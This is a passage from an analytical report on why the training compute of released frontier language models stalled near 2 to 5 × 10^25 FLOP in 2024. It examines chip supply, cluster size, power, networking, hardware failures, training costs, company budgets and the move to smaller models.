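Epoch AI also names 22 models that it believes to be below 10^25 FLOP but cannot confidently rule out. For some, the margin of error extends above 10^25. For others, it had too little information to make an estimate but suspected a large run because of the model's ranking or the developer's resources. Some of the 22 don't belong in this comparison because they are video generators, such as Kling and Seedance, or date from 2025. But the 22 outnumber the models in the table, so the lower edge is uncertain as well as arbitrary.

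Counts at several thresholds show no cluster near 10^25 FLOP, at least through the end of 2023. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, used an Epoch AI database of notable models to forecast how many would exceed various regulatory thresholds. Their figures for 2023 are 54 models above 10^23 FLOP, 19 above 10^24 and 4 above 10^25. The count therefore falls from 35 models between 10^23 and 10^24 FLOP to 15 between 10^24 and 10^25, and then to the 4 above 10^25. The real decline is probably steeper, because the database probably omits more small models than large ones.

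The choice of which models to compare affects the spread more than any of these corrections. Training compute for models as capable as GPT-4, a group that includes DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen2.5 72B, ranges from about 3 × 10^24 to 5 × 10^25 FLOP, a factor of 15. The factor of five applies only to models selected for having used a lot of compute.

### Was the top more crowded than before?

A cut-off at a fixed number can't explain why so many models came close to the largest. Kumar and Manning counted the models each year that were within half an order of magnitude of the largest run to date (at least about a third of its compute). They found three in 2020, four in 2021, and five each in 2022 and 2023.

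They did not count 2024 because models are added to the database some months late, but their forecasting model gave a figure of 16 for that year. In the table above, ten models released in 2024 reached about 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP, a third of Gemini 1.0 Ultra's 5.0 × 10^25. That is twice as many as in 2023, but five of the ten are included because of their test scores, and without them the count is the same as in 2023.

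At least 16 models from 2024 were trained with compute within a factor of ten of the largest run, counting the 14 from that year in the table plus Llama 3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B. That number is not unusual for recent years. Kumar and Manning found 11 such models in 2023 and 19 in 2021. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) gives a historical median of only three a year, for a period starting in 2010.

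The largest run also made up a smaller share of total compute in 2024 than in 2023. Gemini 1.0 Ultra accounted for 37 per cent of the compute that Kumar and Manning record for models released in 2023, and GPT-3 for 46 per cent in 2020. In 2024, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B each accounted for 12 per cent of the compute in the table, and their shares would be even lower if it included smaller models. The largest model's share was also low in 2022, at 15 per cent.

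The estimates bunched during 2024 because training compute rose for the typical large model but not for the largest. The geometric mean was 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP for the table's six models from January to March and 3.0 × 10^25 for its seven from May to August. The rise does not depend on imputation, since the means are still 1.1 and 2.6 × 10^25 without the models whose estimates come from test scores alone. None of the later models passed Gemini 1.0 Ultra, which still had the highest estimate.

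### The missing growth

Epoch AI found that training compute had grown by a factor of four to five a year up to May 2024, both for notable models in general and for the largest. For the ten largest language models at any time, it estimated growth since mid-2020 at a factor of 5.0 a year, with a 90 per cent interval from 3.1 to 7.3. Epoch AI says later data narrowed this range to between 4 and 6.

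Epoch AI checked the trend by projecting forward from GPT-3. If compute had grown four times a year, the largest model would have used 1 × 10^25 FLOP when GPT-4 came out and 4 × 10^25 when Gemini 1.0 Ultra did. At five times a year, the figures would have been 3 × 10^25 and 8 × 10^25. The estimates for the two models, 2.1 × 10^25 and 5.0 × 10^25, lie between these projections, so the largest models were still on trend at the end of 2023.

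The same projection can run on to the end of 2024. From GPT-4's release in mid-March 2023 to 31 December 2024 is 1.8 years, so growth of four times a year gives

2.1 × 10^25 × 4^1.8 = 2.5 × 10^26 FLOP

and growth of five times gives 3.8 × 10^26. Other starting points lead to similar values.

| Starting point | Expected by end of 2024 at 4× a year (FLOP) | At 5× a year (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, May 2020 | 1.8 × 10^26 | 5.0 × 10^26 |
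| GPT-4, March 2023 | 2.5 × 10^26 | 3.8 × 10^26 |
| Gemini 1.0 Ultra, December 2023 | 2.2 × 10^26 | 2.8 × 10^26 |

The largest figure for any model released in 2024 is 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, so Ultra's 5.0 × 10^25 was still the record at the end of the year. That was between an eighth and a fifth of the level the trend would have reached starting from GPT-4. The record had grown by a factor of 1.6 a year since GPT-4, about half the lowest rate in the 90 per cent interval.

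People who followed the industry had expected training compute to keep growing. Patel and Nishball wrote in August 2023 that Google had a clear path to 20 times GPT-4's pretraining compute by the end of 2024, which would be about 4.3 × 10^26 FLOP. Rahman and colleagues projected in April 2024 that the top models would pass 10^26 FLOP that year if the trend held.

The shortfall was much smaller in June 2024, when Patel and Nishball described every released model as roughly GPT-4 level. The trend extrapolated from GPT-4 had then reached 1.2 to 1.6 × 10^26 FLOP, two to three times Ultra's total. Because the record rises in jumps, a gap of that size could have been chance. Over the next six months, the trend more than doubled while the record stayed the same.

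The finding that growth was missing is more solid than the narrow spread, because it depends much less on accurate estimates. It requires only that no released model came near 2.5 × 10^26 FLOP, which would hold even if an estimate were three times too low. Showing that the models used similar amounts of compute requires knowing each total to within a factor of about two, and nobody outside the companies knows most of the totals that precisely.

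Meta's published total for Llama, Google's comparison of Gemini 1.5 Pro with Ultra and the reported cost of Claude 3.5 Sonnet are also independent evidence for upper limits on those models' compute. For GPT-4o, even the estimate that assumes a cluster of 32,000 H100s is less than half of what the lower trend predicts. The estimate based only on GPT-4o's test scores would have to be more than six times too low to reach the trend, but the 90 per cent interval in Epoch AI's test of the method ends at a factor of five.

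The evidence is weakest for o1, which has no compute estimate. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI probably built o1 on a model at least as capable as GPT-4o, but that does not show how much compute that model took. OpenAI could in principle have used a much larger model without saying so.

All of this concerns released models. Grok-3, already in preparation in 2024, came out in February 2025 with an estimated 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP. According to Epoch AI, it was the first model in the database above 10^26. About a year of growth in released models was missing between December 2023 and February 2025, but the long-run rate barely changed. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, still puts growth since 2020 at five times a year.

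### If Gemini 1.0 Ultra was larger

Gemini Ultra used the most training compute of any model through the end of 2024, but its total is among the least certain in the table. Published estimates range from 5 × 10^25 to about 10^26 FLOP, depending mostly on the assumed training time.

If Ultra took 10^26 FLOP to train, it would have been well ahead of the trend of fourfold annual growth from GPT-4, which did not reach that level until late April 2024. The shortfall at the end of 2024 would be a factor of 2.5 to 3.8 instead of five to eight. Growth since GPT-4 would be 2.4 times a year, which is still below the 90 per cent interval, but not far below. Anyone who accepts the higher figure could reasonably describe 2024 as a pause after an unusually large jump.

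The bunching would weaken more. The range of the 18 estimates would widen from a factor of five to a factor of ten, although the standard deviation would rise only from 1.7 to 1.8. No other model in the table would have used even 40 per cent as much compute as Ultra.

A larger Ultra would leave the pause just as long, because later models would have had a higher record to beat. Ultra also could not have closed the gap by itself, because reaching 2.5 × 10^26 FLOP would have taken all 77,000 of Google's reported TPUv4 chips more than 11 months at 40 per cent utilisation. The run would have had to begin before 2023.

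## How far did chips, clusters and power limit a training run in 2023 and 2024?

A model on the trend of fourfold annual growth would have used about 2.5 × 10^26 FLOP by the end of 2024. Training it in 120 days, with 16-bit numbers and 40 per cent utilisation, would take about 61,000 H100s, two and a half times as many as Meta had in either of its two largest clusters at the end of 2023. Hardware limits can therefore explain why no released model was far above 10^26 FLOP by mid-2024, but they explain less well why most of the leading models used only 2 to 4 × 10^25.

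### What a cluster could do in 120 days

The table applies the hardware formula to a 120-day run with 16-bit numbers and 40 per cent utilisation. That was a long run for this period. GPT-4 reportedly took 90 to 100 days, and Epoch AI gives 72 days for Llama 3.1 405B.

| Cluster | Peak rate (10^18 FLOP/s) | Ceiling (10^25 FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| 25,000 A100s (reported for GPT-4) | 7.8 | 3.2 |
| 57,344 TPUv4s (suggested for Gemini 1.0 Ultra) | 15.8 | 6.5 |
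| 16,384 H100s (used for Llama 3.1 405B) | 16.2 | 6.7 |
| 24,576 H100s (one Meta cluster) | 24.3 | 10 |
| 30,000 H100s | 29.7 | 12 |
| 100,000 H100s | 98.9 | 41 |

GPT-4's estimated 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP is about two thirds of its cluster's ceiling, and Gemini Ultra's 5.0 × 10^25 is about three quarters. Llama used only 38 per cent of its cluster's ceiling, because Meta trained it on 16,384 of the cluster's 24,576 chips and finished well before 120 days.

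A developer willing to train with 8-bit numbers (FP8) needed about 35,000 H100s to keep up with the trend, instead of 61,000. With FP8 at 35 per cent utilisation, 30,000 H100s could do 2.2 × 10^26 FLOP in 120 days, which is close to the trend. Inflection AI was already using FP8 in 2023, but Meta trained Llama with 16-bit numbers.

### Were there clusters above 30,000 H100s before 2024?

For his upper limit of 10^26 FLOP, Vladimir Nesov assumed that no training cluster was much larger than 30,000 H100s before 2024. The next table gives the sizes of the main known clusters in H100 equivalents, based on peak 16-bit performance.

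| Date | Cluster | Equivalent in H100s |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Microsoft, for OpenAI: 10,000 V100s | 1,300 |
| 2022 | Microsoft, for GPT-4: 20,000 to 25,000 A100s | 6,300 to 7,900 |
| 2023 | Google, for Gemini: 57,344 to 77,000 TPUv4s at several sites | 16,000 to 21,000 |
| November 2023 | Microsoft's Eagle: 14,400 H100s, part of a larger system | at least 14,400 |
| Late 2023 | Meta: two clusters of 24,576 H100s | 24,576 each |
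| 2024 | Several companies: about 100,000 H100s | 100,000 |

Meta (2025) described its two clusters as "amongst the largest in the world in 2023", which is consistent with Nesov's limit. Google's reported chips also fall below that limit, even if all 77,000 are counted.

Microsoft is the main reason to doubt Nesov's date. Lockwood's *Microsoft supercomputers* collects public statements, including a remark that Eagle's 14,400 H100s were a "tiny fraction" of a system that Microsoft was building for OpenAI. Taken literally, the remark implies a system of far more than 30,000 H100s. But Microsoft was still bringing the system online in November 2023, and in May 2024 its chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, said that the company had "just deployed" it. Scott gave no chip count, but he compared the machines that trained GPT-3 and GPT-4 to a shark and an orca, and the new one to a whale. The new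 system may well have passed 30,000 H100s in early 2024, so Nesov's date could be right by only a few months.

Lockwood also notes that 19,200 A100s from a former Microsoft supercomputer appeared on eBay in October 2026. They may have come from the company's Iowa site, where OpenAI probably trained GPT-4. If so, the listing supports SemiAnalysis's later count of about 20,000 chips in the GPT-4 cluster over its original 25,000, although Microsoft could have kept or scrapped others.

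The fullest public dataset of clusters is too incomplete to rule out a larger, unrecorded cluster. Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025), in *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, estimate that it covers 10 to 20 per cent of the world's capacity and about half of the systems behind the 25 largest training runs. Their power figures are a looser check. The first systems in the dataset to need more than 100 megawatts (MW) date from 2024. At Epoch AI's figure of 1,700 watts for each H100, including cooling, 100 MW powers 59,000 chips. A hidden cluster big enough for an on-trend run using 16-bit numbers would have needed slightly more than 100 MW, at a time when no known system did.

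### Waiting for chips

*GPU Shortage Intensifies* reported that Nvidia began full production of the H100 in September 2022. *NVIDIA AI GPU Customers Reportedly Selling Off Excess Hardware* put the normal delivery time for H100 servers in 2023 at 36 to 52 weeks. A company that ordered in January 2023 would therefore have received its servers between September 2023 and January 2024, about when the first clusters of more than 20,000 H100s appeared.

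In August 2023, the widely shared blog post *Nvidia H100 GPUs* suggested that the supply of these chips might be holding AI back. VentureBeat's *Nvidia GPU shortage is top gossip of Silicon Valley* reported guesses that OpenAI wanted 50,000 H100s, Inflection 22,000 and Meta perhaps 25,000. The analyst Dylan Patel told Fierce Electronics that network equipment was short too (*'Huge' GPU supply shortage due to AI needs, analyst Dylan Patel says*, 2023).

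Yet the total supply was large compared with the needs of one run. Pilz and colleagues cite reports that Nvidia shipped about 500,000 H100s in 2023, enough for 20 clusters the size of Meta's. The largest buyers reportedly received up to 150,000 each. *Estimates of GPU or equivalent resources of large AI players* identifies Microsoft as the most likely source of about 19 per cent of Nvidia's revenue in the fiscal year that ended in January 2024. The same share of the 500,000 H100s would be 95,000 chips, more than enough for a run on trend if Microsoft had received them early and put them in one place.

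But companies also needed those chips to run models for customers. SemiAnalysis' *AI Capacity Constraints* reported in 2023 that OpenAI lacked the chips to deploy models that accept images or longer texts. The shortage eased in early 2024, and some buyers resold their H100s. Even then, companies that trained their own language models wanted more than they could get, according to Tom's Hardware's *Buyers of Nvidia's highest-end H100 AI GPU are reportedly reselling them*.

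### From cluster to released model

A long time passes between building a new cluster and releasing a model trained on it. Meta completed its clusters in late 2023, more than a year after full production of the H100 began, and released Llama 3.1 405B in July 2024. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it seven months later.

A model released by the end of 2024, after 120 days of training and three months of tuning and testing, had to start training by early June. That month, Patel and Nishball described OpenAI and Microsoft, xAI and Meta as still racing to build clusters of 100,000 GPUs. The leading clusters had reached that size by September, according to *Multi-Datacenter Training* (Patel, Nishball and Eliahou Ontiveros, 2024). That was too late for a four-month run to produce a model for release in 2024. Most models released that year were therefore trained on the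 clusters available in 2023 and the first months of 2024.

### Power in one building

An A100 draws up to 400 watts and an H100 up to 700. Epoch AI estimates that servers, networking and cooling raise the total to about 1,700 watts per H100. If the overhead is proportionally the same for an A100, the 25,000 A100s reported for GPT-4 needed about 24 MW. The 16,384 H100s that trained Llama needed 28 MW and could do twice as much computation in the same time. The H100 thus allowed computing capacity to double once at almost the same power, but further growth needed much more electricity.

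Meta designed each of its 24,576-chip clusters to use all the power in one data centre building, typically in the low tens of megawatts. Epoch AI puts the power needed for such a cluster at 42 MW. Meta's *Training large language models at scale* (2024) explains that there was no time to change the cooling, so engineers had to keep the chips air-cooled. They moved supporting equipment out of the hall to fit in more chips.

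A cluster of 100,000 H100s needs about 150 MW, not counting cooling, which is five times as much as El Capitan, the largest supercomputer at a US national laboratory. Patel and Nishball wrote in June 2024 that no single data centre building had room for a new cluster of that size, so companies had to spread the chips over several buildings on one campus. xAI was converting an old factory in Memphis.

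The difficulty was getting 150 MW in one place. North American AI data centres had 3 gigawatts in total at the end of 2023, twenty times that amount, according to a SemiAnalysis count cited by Epoch AI. Meta later emptied five data centres, displacing other work, and assembled 129,000 H100s within months. That was an average of about 26,000 per building, close to the size of its earlier clusters.

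### Networking

Frontier models train synchronously. After each batch of text, the chips combine the parameter changes they have calculated, and none can move on until the slowest has finished. One chip that runs 10 per cent slow delays the whole run by 10 per cent. Patel and colleagues describe a ByteDance run in which utilisation fell from 40 to 30 per cent as more chips slowed down. Engineers had to remove the slow chips and restart the run.

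Larger clusters also need more layers of switches and longer cables. The cheaper optical links reach about 50 metres. Links that reach between 500 metres and 2 kilometres can cost two and a half times as much, and longer ones more than ten times. To save money, builders divide a big cluster into islands with fast connections inside and slower ones between them. Patel and Nishball describe one design for about 100,000 chips that has four islands of 24,576 H100s each, with seven times as much bandwidth within an island as between islands.

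Meta's experience suggests that networking delayed larger runs without fixing a maximum size. Its biggest earlier cluster on Ethernet, the standard technology for data centre networks, had about 4,000 GPUs, while its biggest on InfiniBand, Nvidia's alternative, had 16,000. Meta was unsure which would work better with 24,576 GPUs, so it built one cluster of that size with each. Meta (2024) reported that communication in its large clusters at first ran at 10 to 90 per cent of the ideal speed, while small clusters exceeded 90 per cent from the start. The large clusters also exceeded 90 per cent after engineers changed the software and the routing.

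### Hardware failures

Meta's Llama 3 paper reports 466 interruptions during 54 days of training on up to 16,384 H100s. Of these, 47 were planned, for example to update software, and 419 were unexpected, about one every three hours. Confirmed or suspected hardware faults caused about 78 per cent of the unexpected interruptions. Because one failed GPU can stop the entire job, each interruption could idle thousands of working chips. Even so, Meta's staff had to make significant interventions only three times.

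Meta lost less than 10 per cent of its time, so each unexpected interruption took up no more than about 19 minutes on average. If that stays the same and failures rise in proportion to the number of chips, a cluster of 30,000 H100s would fail roughly every 100 minutes and lose up to 18 per cent of its time. A cluster of 100,000 would fail roughly every 30 minutes and could lose about 60 per cent.

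Patel and Nishball reached a similar result from the network alone. If each chip's link fails once in five years on average, a cluster with 100,000 links has its first failure after about 26 minutes. They concluded that such a cluster would spend more time restarting than training if it used the usual recovery method, in which software saves the model's state at intervals and returns to the last copy after a failure. A faster method copies the lost state from the memory of other GPUs and repeats at most one step. Most leading laboratories had adopted it by mid-2024, according to the article. Failures were therefore a manageable loss at 30,000 chips, but at 100,000 they could have ruined a run for a developer without software for faster recovery.

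### Why laboratories did not simply train for longer

A smaller cluster can reach any total if it runs for long enough. At 40 per cent utilisation, all 24,576 H100s in one of Meta's clusters would have taken about ten months to do 2.5 × 10^26 FLOP. A run that began on 1 January 2024 would have ended in late October. After three months of tuning and testing, the model would have come out in January 2025. The GPT-4 cluster, at the utilisation reported for it, would have taken three years to do the same amount of computation.

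The main argument against such long runs is that chips and methods improve in the meantime. Suppose a laboratory has a fixed release date, and that whatever it can use at the start of training improves by a factor of g a year. A longer run has to start earlier, with worse chips and methods. The result of a run of L years is then proportional to

L × g^(−L), which is highest when L = 1 ÷ ln g

Pilz and colleagues estimate that the peak performance of the leading company-owned clusters grew by a factor of 2.7 a year. That growth alone makes the best length for a training run about 12 months. If better methods add another factor of four a year, as Dario Amodei of Anthropic guessed, the combined growth factor g is 10.8 and the best length is five months. A 100-day run then achieves 92 per cent of the maximum, so running longer gains little. With g at 2.7, it achieves only 56 per cent. The case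 for short runs therefore depends mostly on how fast methods improve, which is hard to measure. It also assumes that the laboratory can get newer chips when it wants them, and in 2023 many could not.

Competition probably shortened runs further. Between January and August 2024, Meta released Llama 3.1 405B, and other companies released 12 models with estimated training compute of at least 10^25 FLOP. If Meta had used its cluster for a ten-month run, it would have had no new model of that size to compete with them, and it might not have discovered a design mistake made in January until autumn.

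Pilz and colleagues estimate that the largest training runs grew longer by a factor of 1.4 a year between 2019 and 2025, and that the performance of company clusters, measured in the fastest number format, grew by a factor of 3.0. Multiplying the two gives 4.2, the usual figure for annual growth in training compute. If runs had stayed the same length, compute would have grown only threefold a year.

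### Did the largest clusters have capacity to spare?

Pilz and colleagues also report that between 2019 and 2025, the largest company clusters consistently had about ten times the performance that the largest training runs required. If that was true in 2023, developers could have trained much larger models on the clusters they already had, which seems to contradict the hardware explanation.

Part of the gap comes from the method. The comparison uses each chip's fastest number format, which doubles the apparent capacity of an H100 for training runs that use 16-bit numbers. It also estimates when a run began by subtracting its length from the publication date. For GPT-4 that gives a start date of December 2022, about seven months after training must have started and four months after OpenAI had finished it. Clusters that grow by a factor of 2.7 a year become 1.8 times as powerful in seven months.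 For a case like GPT-4, correcting both problems would reduce the factor of ten to about three.

Training Llama with 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP in 72 days at 40 per cent utilisation requires a peak rate of 1.5 × 10^19 FLOP/s. Meta's full cluster had a peak rate 1.6 times as high with 16-bit numbers and 3.2 times as high with FP8. That was enough to double or triple a typical run, but not enough for the tenfold increase over GPT-4 needed to stay on trend.

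### Google and the twentyfold forecast

Google is the hardest case to explain by hardware limits. It had its own chips, called TPUs, so it did not depend on Nvidia, and it had already trained Gemini Ultra across several data centres. Patel and colleagues estimate that its sites around Omaha and Council Bluffs had more than 500 MW of capacity in 2023, much of it for TPUs. Pilz and colleagues cite a report that Google made about 2 million TPUs that year, but warn that public data are very limited.

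Patel and Nishball based their August 2023 forecast on these advantages, predicting five times GPT-4's pretraining compute by the end of that year and twenty times by the end of 2024. The first prediction was partly right, since the published estimates for Gemini Ultra are 2.4 to 4.8 times the estimate for GPT-4.

No model that Google released in 2024 is known to have come near the second target, about 4.3 × 10^26 FLOP. A 120-day run of that size needs the equivalent of 105,000 H100s, or 377,000 TPUv4s. Google probably had that many chips in total, but many were running its products, and no public source shows that it could have connected enough of them for one run. In February 2024 it released Gemini 1.5 Pro, a mid-size model that took less compute than Ultra.

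In September 2024, Patel and colleagues wrote that Google's models lagged behind those of OpenAI and Anthropic even though Google had more computing power. They blamed weaker synthetic data, reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and model design, and expected Gemini 2 to catch up. If they were right, Google had more to gain in 2024 from better methods than from a run twenty times the size of GPT-4's. The original forecast had also left open whether Google would release such large models. Epoch AI gives no compute figure for Gemini 2.0 Pro, so it is unknown whether Google did a run of that size and released the result later.

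## How far did money, and choices about spending it, limit a training run?

Training a model with about 2 × 10^25 FLOP cost tens of millions of dollars. By 2024 that was a small part of OpenAI's computing bill, so lack of money cannot explain why its released models stayed at that scale. Anthropic's budget was much tighter in 2023. Developers also had a reason to prefer small models, which are cheaper to serve to customers, but a small model can take as much compute to train as a large one.

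### What GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra cost

Cottier and colleagues estimate that the final training run of GPT-4 cost $40 million and that of Gemini Ultra $30 million. These figures cover electricity and the value the hardware lost during the run, rather than its full purchase price, because the chips remain useful afterwards. This method is called amortisation. Cottier and colleagues assume that hardware loses about 28 per cent of its value each year, because newer chips do more for the same price.

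For GPT-4, the rough calculation starts with a cluster that cost about $800 million. The A100 was about two years old when OpenAI started training, so the hardware was by then worth about $420 million. It lost another 8 per cent, or $35 million, over the 95 days of training. Electricity and small differences in the assumed dates would account for the rest of the $40 million estimate. The method leaves out the data centre building and the interest on any loans.

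GPT-4's training run would have cost around $80 million at cloud rental prices. Such prices give totals about twice as high on average, and they include the provider's profit and the risk that chips stand idle.

Gemini Ultra used more than twice as much compute as GPT-4 but comes out cheaper, mainly because Google makes its own chips. Nobody outside Google knows what a TPUv4 costs. Cottier and colleagues estimated $2,203 from manufacturing costs and $12,119 from the price of comparable GPUs, and used a value in between, $5,176. The run would have cost about $14 million at the lower price and about $68 million at the higher one.

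### Why another estimate for GPT-4 is half a billion dollars

The AI researcher Yafah Edelman estimated that GPT-4 cost about $500 million. Edelman counted the full purchase price of the hardware, plus salaries, power and other running costs while OpenAI was developing the model. The main evidence was a leaked projection that OpenAI would spend $416 million on computing and data, $89 million on staff and $39 million on other expenses in 2022, the year it trained GPT-4.

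Edelman counted all the hardware because the lowest rental prices require a commitment of several years, which continues long after the training run has ended. A company that wants to train a frontier model therefore needs far more money than the run itself uses. The full hardware cost is a good measure of what it takes to enter the business, but it overstates the cost of a single model because the same chips go on to train other models and serve customers. OpenAI's 2022 spending also paid for research unrelated to GPT-4.

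The published figures for GPT-4 measure quite different things.

| What the figure covers | Cost of GPT-4 | Estimate by |
|---|---|---|
| Final run: loss of hardware value and electricity | $40 million | Cottier and colleagues |
| Final run: rental under a long contract | about $60 million | Edelman |
| Hardware for the final run and all experiments, amortised | $90 million | Cottier and colleagues |
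| Hardware purchase, staff and power | about $500 million | Edelman |
| Purchase of the cluster alone | $800 million | Cottier and colleagues |

The last two rows conflict, since the cluster alone should not cost more than the cluster and staff together. The difference comes from the price of an A100. Edelman assumed $15,000 per chip and that chips make up 70 per cent of a cluster's cost, which gives about $540 million for a cluster of 25,000 chips. The $800 million figure works out to $32,000 per chip, including its share of servers and networking.

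Staff costs are also substantial. When Cottier and colleagues counted equity, pay for researchers and engineers made up 29 to 49 per cent of the full development cost across GPT-4, Gemini Ultra and two older models. Hardware made up 47 to 64 per cent. Dividing GPT-4's $90 million by those hardware shares gives a full development cost of $140 million to $190 million.

### Which companies could have paid for a larger run?

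A model on the trend of fourfold annual growth would have used 2.5 × 10^26 FLOP by the end of 2024. That run would have cost about $350 million at $2 per H100-hour and 40 per cent utilisation in 16-bit arithmetic. The table compares that cost with what three developers spent on computing.

| Company and period | Computing bill | Cost of the run as a share of the bill |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023 | $433 million | 81% |
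| Anthropic, 2024 | about $2.4 billion | 14% |
| OpenAI, 2024 | about $6.8 billion | 5% |
| Zhipu AI, first half of 2025 | $192 million | 183% |

Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* gives the figure for Anthropic in 2023, which includes infrastructure as well as computing. If Anthropic had spent all of it on H100s at $2 an hour, it could have done 3.1 × 10^26 FLOP in the year. At $4 an hour and 30 per cent utilisation, the total would have been 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP.

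One model could take only part of that, because the company also had to serve customers and run experiments. No public breakdown exists for 2023, but figures from later years give some idea of the split. Epoch AI estimates from press reports that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on training and research in 2025 and about $2.7 billion on serving customers, which puts the research share at 60 per cent. That share seems to have stayed high. Downing (2026) reported in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* that serving customers took less than a third of the compute bill in the first half of 2026. OpenAI's research share in 2024 was about 74 per cent. Shares of 60 to 74 per cent would have left Anthropic $260 million to $320 million for research and training in 2023.

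The more experiments a model needed, the less of this could have gone into its final run. Cottier and colleagues assume that developing a model takes 1.2 to 4 times the compute of its final run. On that assumption, Anthropic could have put between $65 million and $270 million into a single run, enough for 4.6 × 10^25 to 1.9 × 10^26 FLOP. The upper end would have meant developing only one model that year, with hardly any experiments. Anthropic released Claude 2 in July 2023 and was preparing the three Claude 3 models, so the lower end is more realistic.

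A training run of the size Epoch AI estimates for Claude 3 Opus would have cost about $23 million, or 5 per cent of what Anthropic spent on computing in 2023. Anthropic could have paid for a run two or three times as large without rearranging its whole budget. But a run of 10^26 FLOP, roughly the size expected from the trend when Opus came out in March 2024, would have cost $140 million, a third of its 2023 computing spending. Money was probably a real limit for Anthropic in 2023 at about that scale.

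The limit did not last, and by early 2024 Anthropic could have afforded a larger model than Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic's leaked IPO prospectus details steep losses, rapid growth* that Anthropic spent $7.33 billion on computing and infrastructure in 2025, three times as much as in 2024. That puts 2024 spending at about $2.4 billion, more than five times the 2023 figure. Anthropic trained Claude 3.5 Sonnet in roughly the first four months of 2024. If spending grew fivefold over the year, it came to about $430 million in those months. A $40 million run, in line with Amodei's remark about Sonnet's cost, would have used less than a tenth of that.

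Smaller developers had less money to spend on training. A model on trend in February 2024 would have cost Mistral AI about seven times as much as Mistral Large did. Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) spent $183 million on research computing in the first half of 2025 and only $9 million on serving customers, according to company documents that Epoch AI used. It presumably spent less in 2024, so it could not have paid for a $350 million run without raising far more money.

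Google and Meta owned their chips, so they had spent most of the money before training began. Vladimir Nesov used a round figure of $40,000 for an H100 with its supporting infrastructure, which makes each of Meta's two clusters of 24,576 chips worth about $1 billion. The 30.84 million GPU-hours that Meta used to train Llama 3.1 405B would cost $62 million to rent. Renting a whole cluster for 120 days would cost $142 million, but Meta would mainly have given up other uses of its chips.

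### OpenAI spent most of its research computing on other things

OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and training compute in 2024 and $1.8 billion on inference (running finished models for users), according to Epoch AI. The figures come from press reports about documents that OpenAI showed investors in September 2024, so the last quarter is a projection. The reports gave $3 billion for training and $1 billion for research, with the research cost spread over "multiple years". Epoch AI assumed two years and doubled the research figure, which raised the total from $4 billion to $5 billion.

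Epoch AI then estimated what went into the final runs of the models that OpenAI released or announced between spring 2024 and spring 2025. The most expensive was GPT-4.5, which came out in February 2025. OpenAI probably trained it between May and September 2024, on 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days, at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. The geometric middle of each range gives

63,000 chips × 122 days × 24 hours × $2.12 = about $390 million

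For the other models Epoch AI gives ranges of training compute. The table converts them at $2 per H100-hour and 40 per cent utilisation.

| Model | Middle estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | $390 million | $1,190 million |
| GPT-4o | $31 million | $70 million |
| Sora Turbo (video generator) | $14 million | $140 million |
| GPT-4o mini | $4 million | $14 million |
| o1, o3 and related reasoning models | $2 million | $25 million |
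| Updates and variants of GPT-4o | $3 million | $70 million |
| Total | about $450 million | about $1.5 billion |

Final training runs took about 9 per cent of OpenAI's $5 billion research bill. If every estimate were at its high end, which is very unlikely, the share would have been 30 per cent, or 38 per cent if the bill was only $4 billion. The rest went into trial runs, experiments with new methods, and perhaps models that OpenAI never released.

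OpenAI's research bill was thus about 11 times the cost of its final runs, far above the factor of 1.2 to 4 that Cottier and colleagues used for total development compute. They based their factor on older, simpler projects such as GPT-3 and Meta's OPT-175B. It also covers the development of only one model, while OpenAI's bill covers research across the whole company, including work on models that appeared a year or more later.

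GPT-4o's final run accounts for well under 1 per cent of the research bill, and no more than 3 per cent even by Nesov's much higher estimate of its compute. OpenAI trained the model partly in 2023, when the company had less to spend. If its spending grew at a steady rate between the leaked 2022 projection and 2024, OpenAI spent about $1.7 billion on computing in 2023. A run of 10^26 FLOP would have cost 8 per cent of that.

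However, more money alone could not buy a bigger run, because a single run had to fit on chips that were connected to one another. At $2 an hour, $5 billion pays for about 285,000 H100s running all year, and no cluster of that size existed. OpenAI could still spend the money on many experiments at once in different places. GPT-4.5 shows that OpenAI was willing to spend several hundred million dollars on a run once it had a large enough cluster. Cottier and colleagues note that Amodei expected developers to spend close to a billion dollars on a single run in 2024, which would have bought about 7 × 10^26 FLOP at the prices used here.

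### The move to smaller models

Developers could also decide that a larger model was not worth having. Until GPT-4, each generation of leading models had many more parameters than the last. Ege Erdil, then a researcher at Epoch AI, argued in *Frontier language models have become much smaller* (2024) that this trend reversed in 2023. Erdil estimated that GPT-4o had about 200 billion parameters and Claude 3.5 Sonnet about 400 billion, compared with a reported 1.8 trillion for GPT-4.

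His evidence is how fast and how cheaply the companies served their models.

| Model | Price per million output tokens | Output tokens per second |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | $60 | – |
| GPT-4 Turbo | $30 | up to about 55 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $15 | about 60 |
| GPT-4o (November 2024) | $10 | 100 to 150 |

A model's speed is a clue to its size because the model generates one token at a time, and the chips have to read its parameters from memory for each token. A mixture-of-experts design does little to reduce this reading, because a server handles many users at once and their requests together use nearly all the experts. At one byte each, 1.8 trillion parameters take up 1.8 terabytes. A group of 32 H100s can read about 107 terabytes per second, so it can read the whole model at most 60 times a second. Eight H100s could read a model an eighth of the size almost 120 times a second.

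Using a more detailed model of serving costs, with Nvidia's H200 chip at $3 an hour, Erdil concluded that GPT-4o was probably about an eighth of GPT-4's size. He warned that this could easily be off by a factor of two. A developer can also increase speed in other ways, such as using more chips or having a small model draft several tokens for the large one to check together. Prices also depend on profit margins, which OpenAI may have cut to compete.

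The estimate for Claude 3.5 Sonnet is weaker. Erdil accepts that, with a very well optimised system, Anthropic could perhaps have served a model as large as GPT-4 at that speed and price without a loss. He estimated a lower number because Anthropic probably charged well above its costs, and because the model stayed fast even with very long texts.

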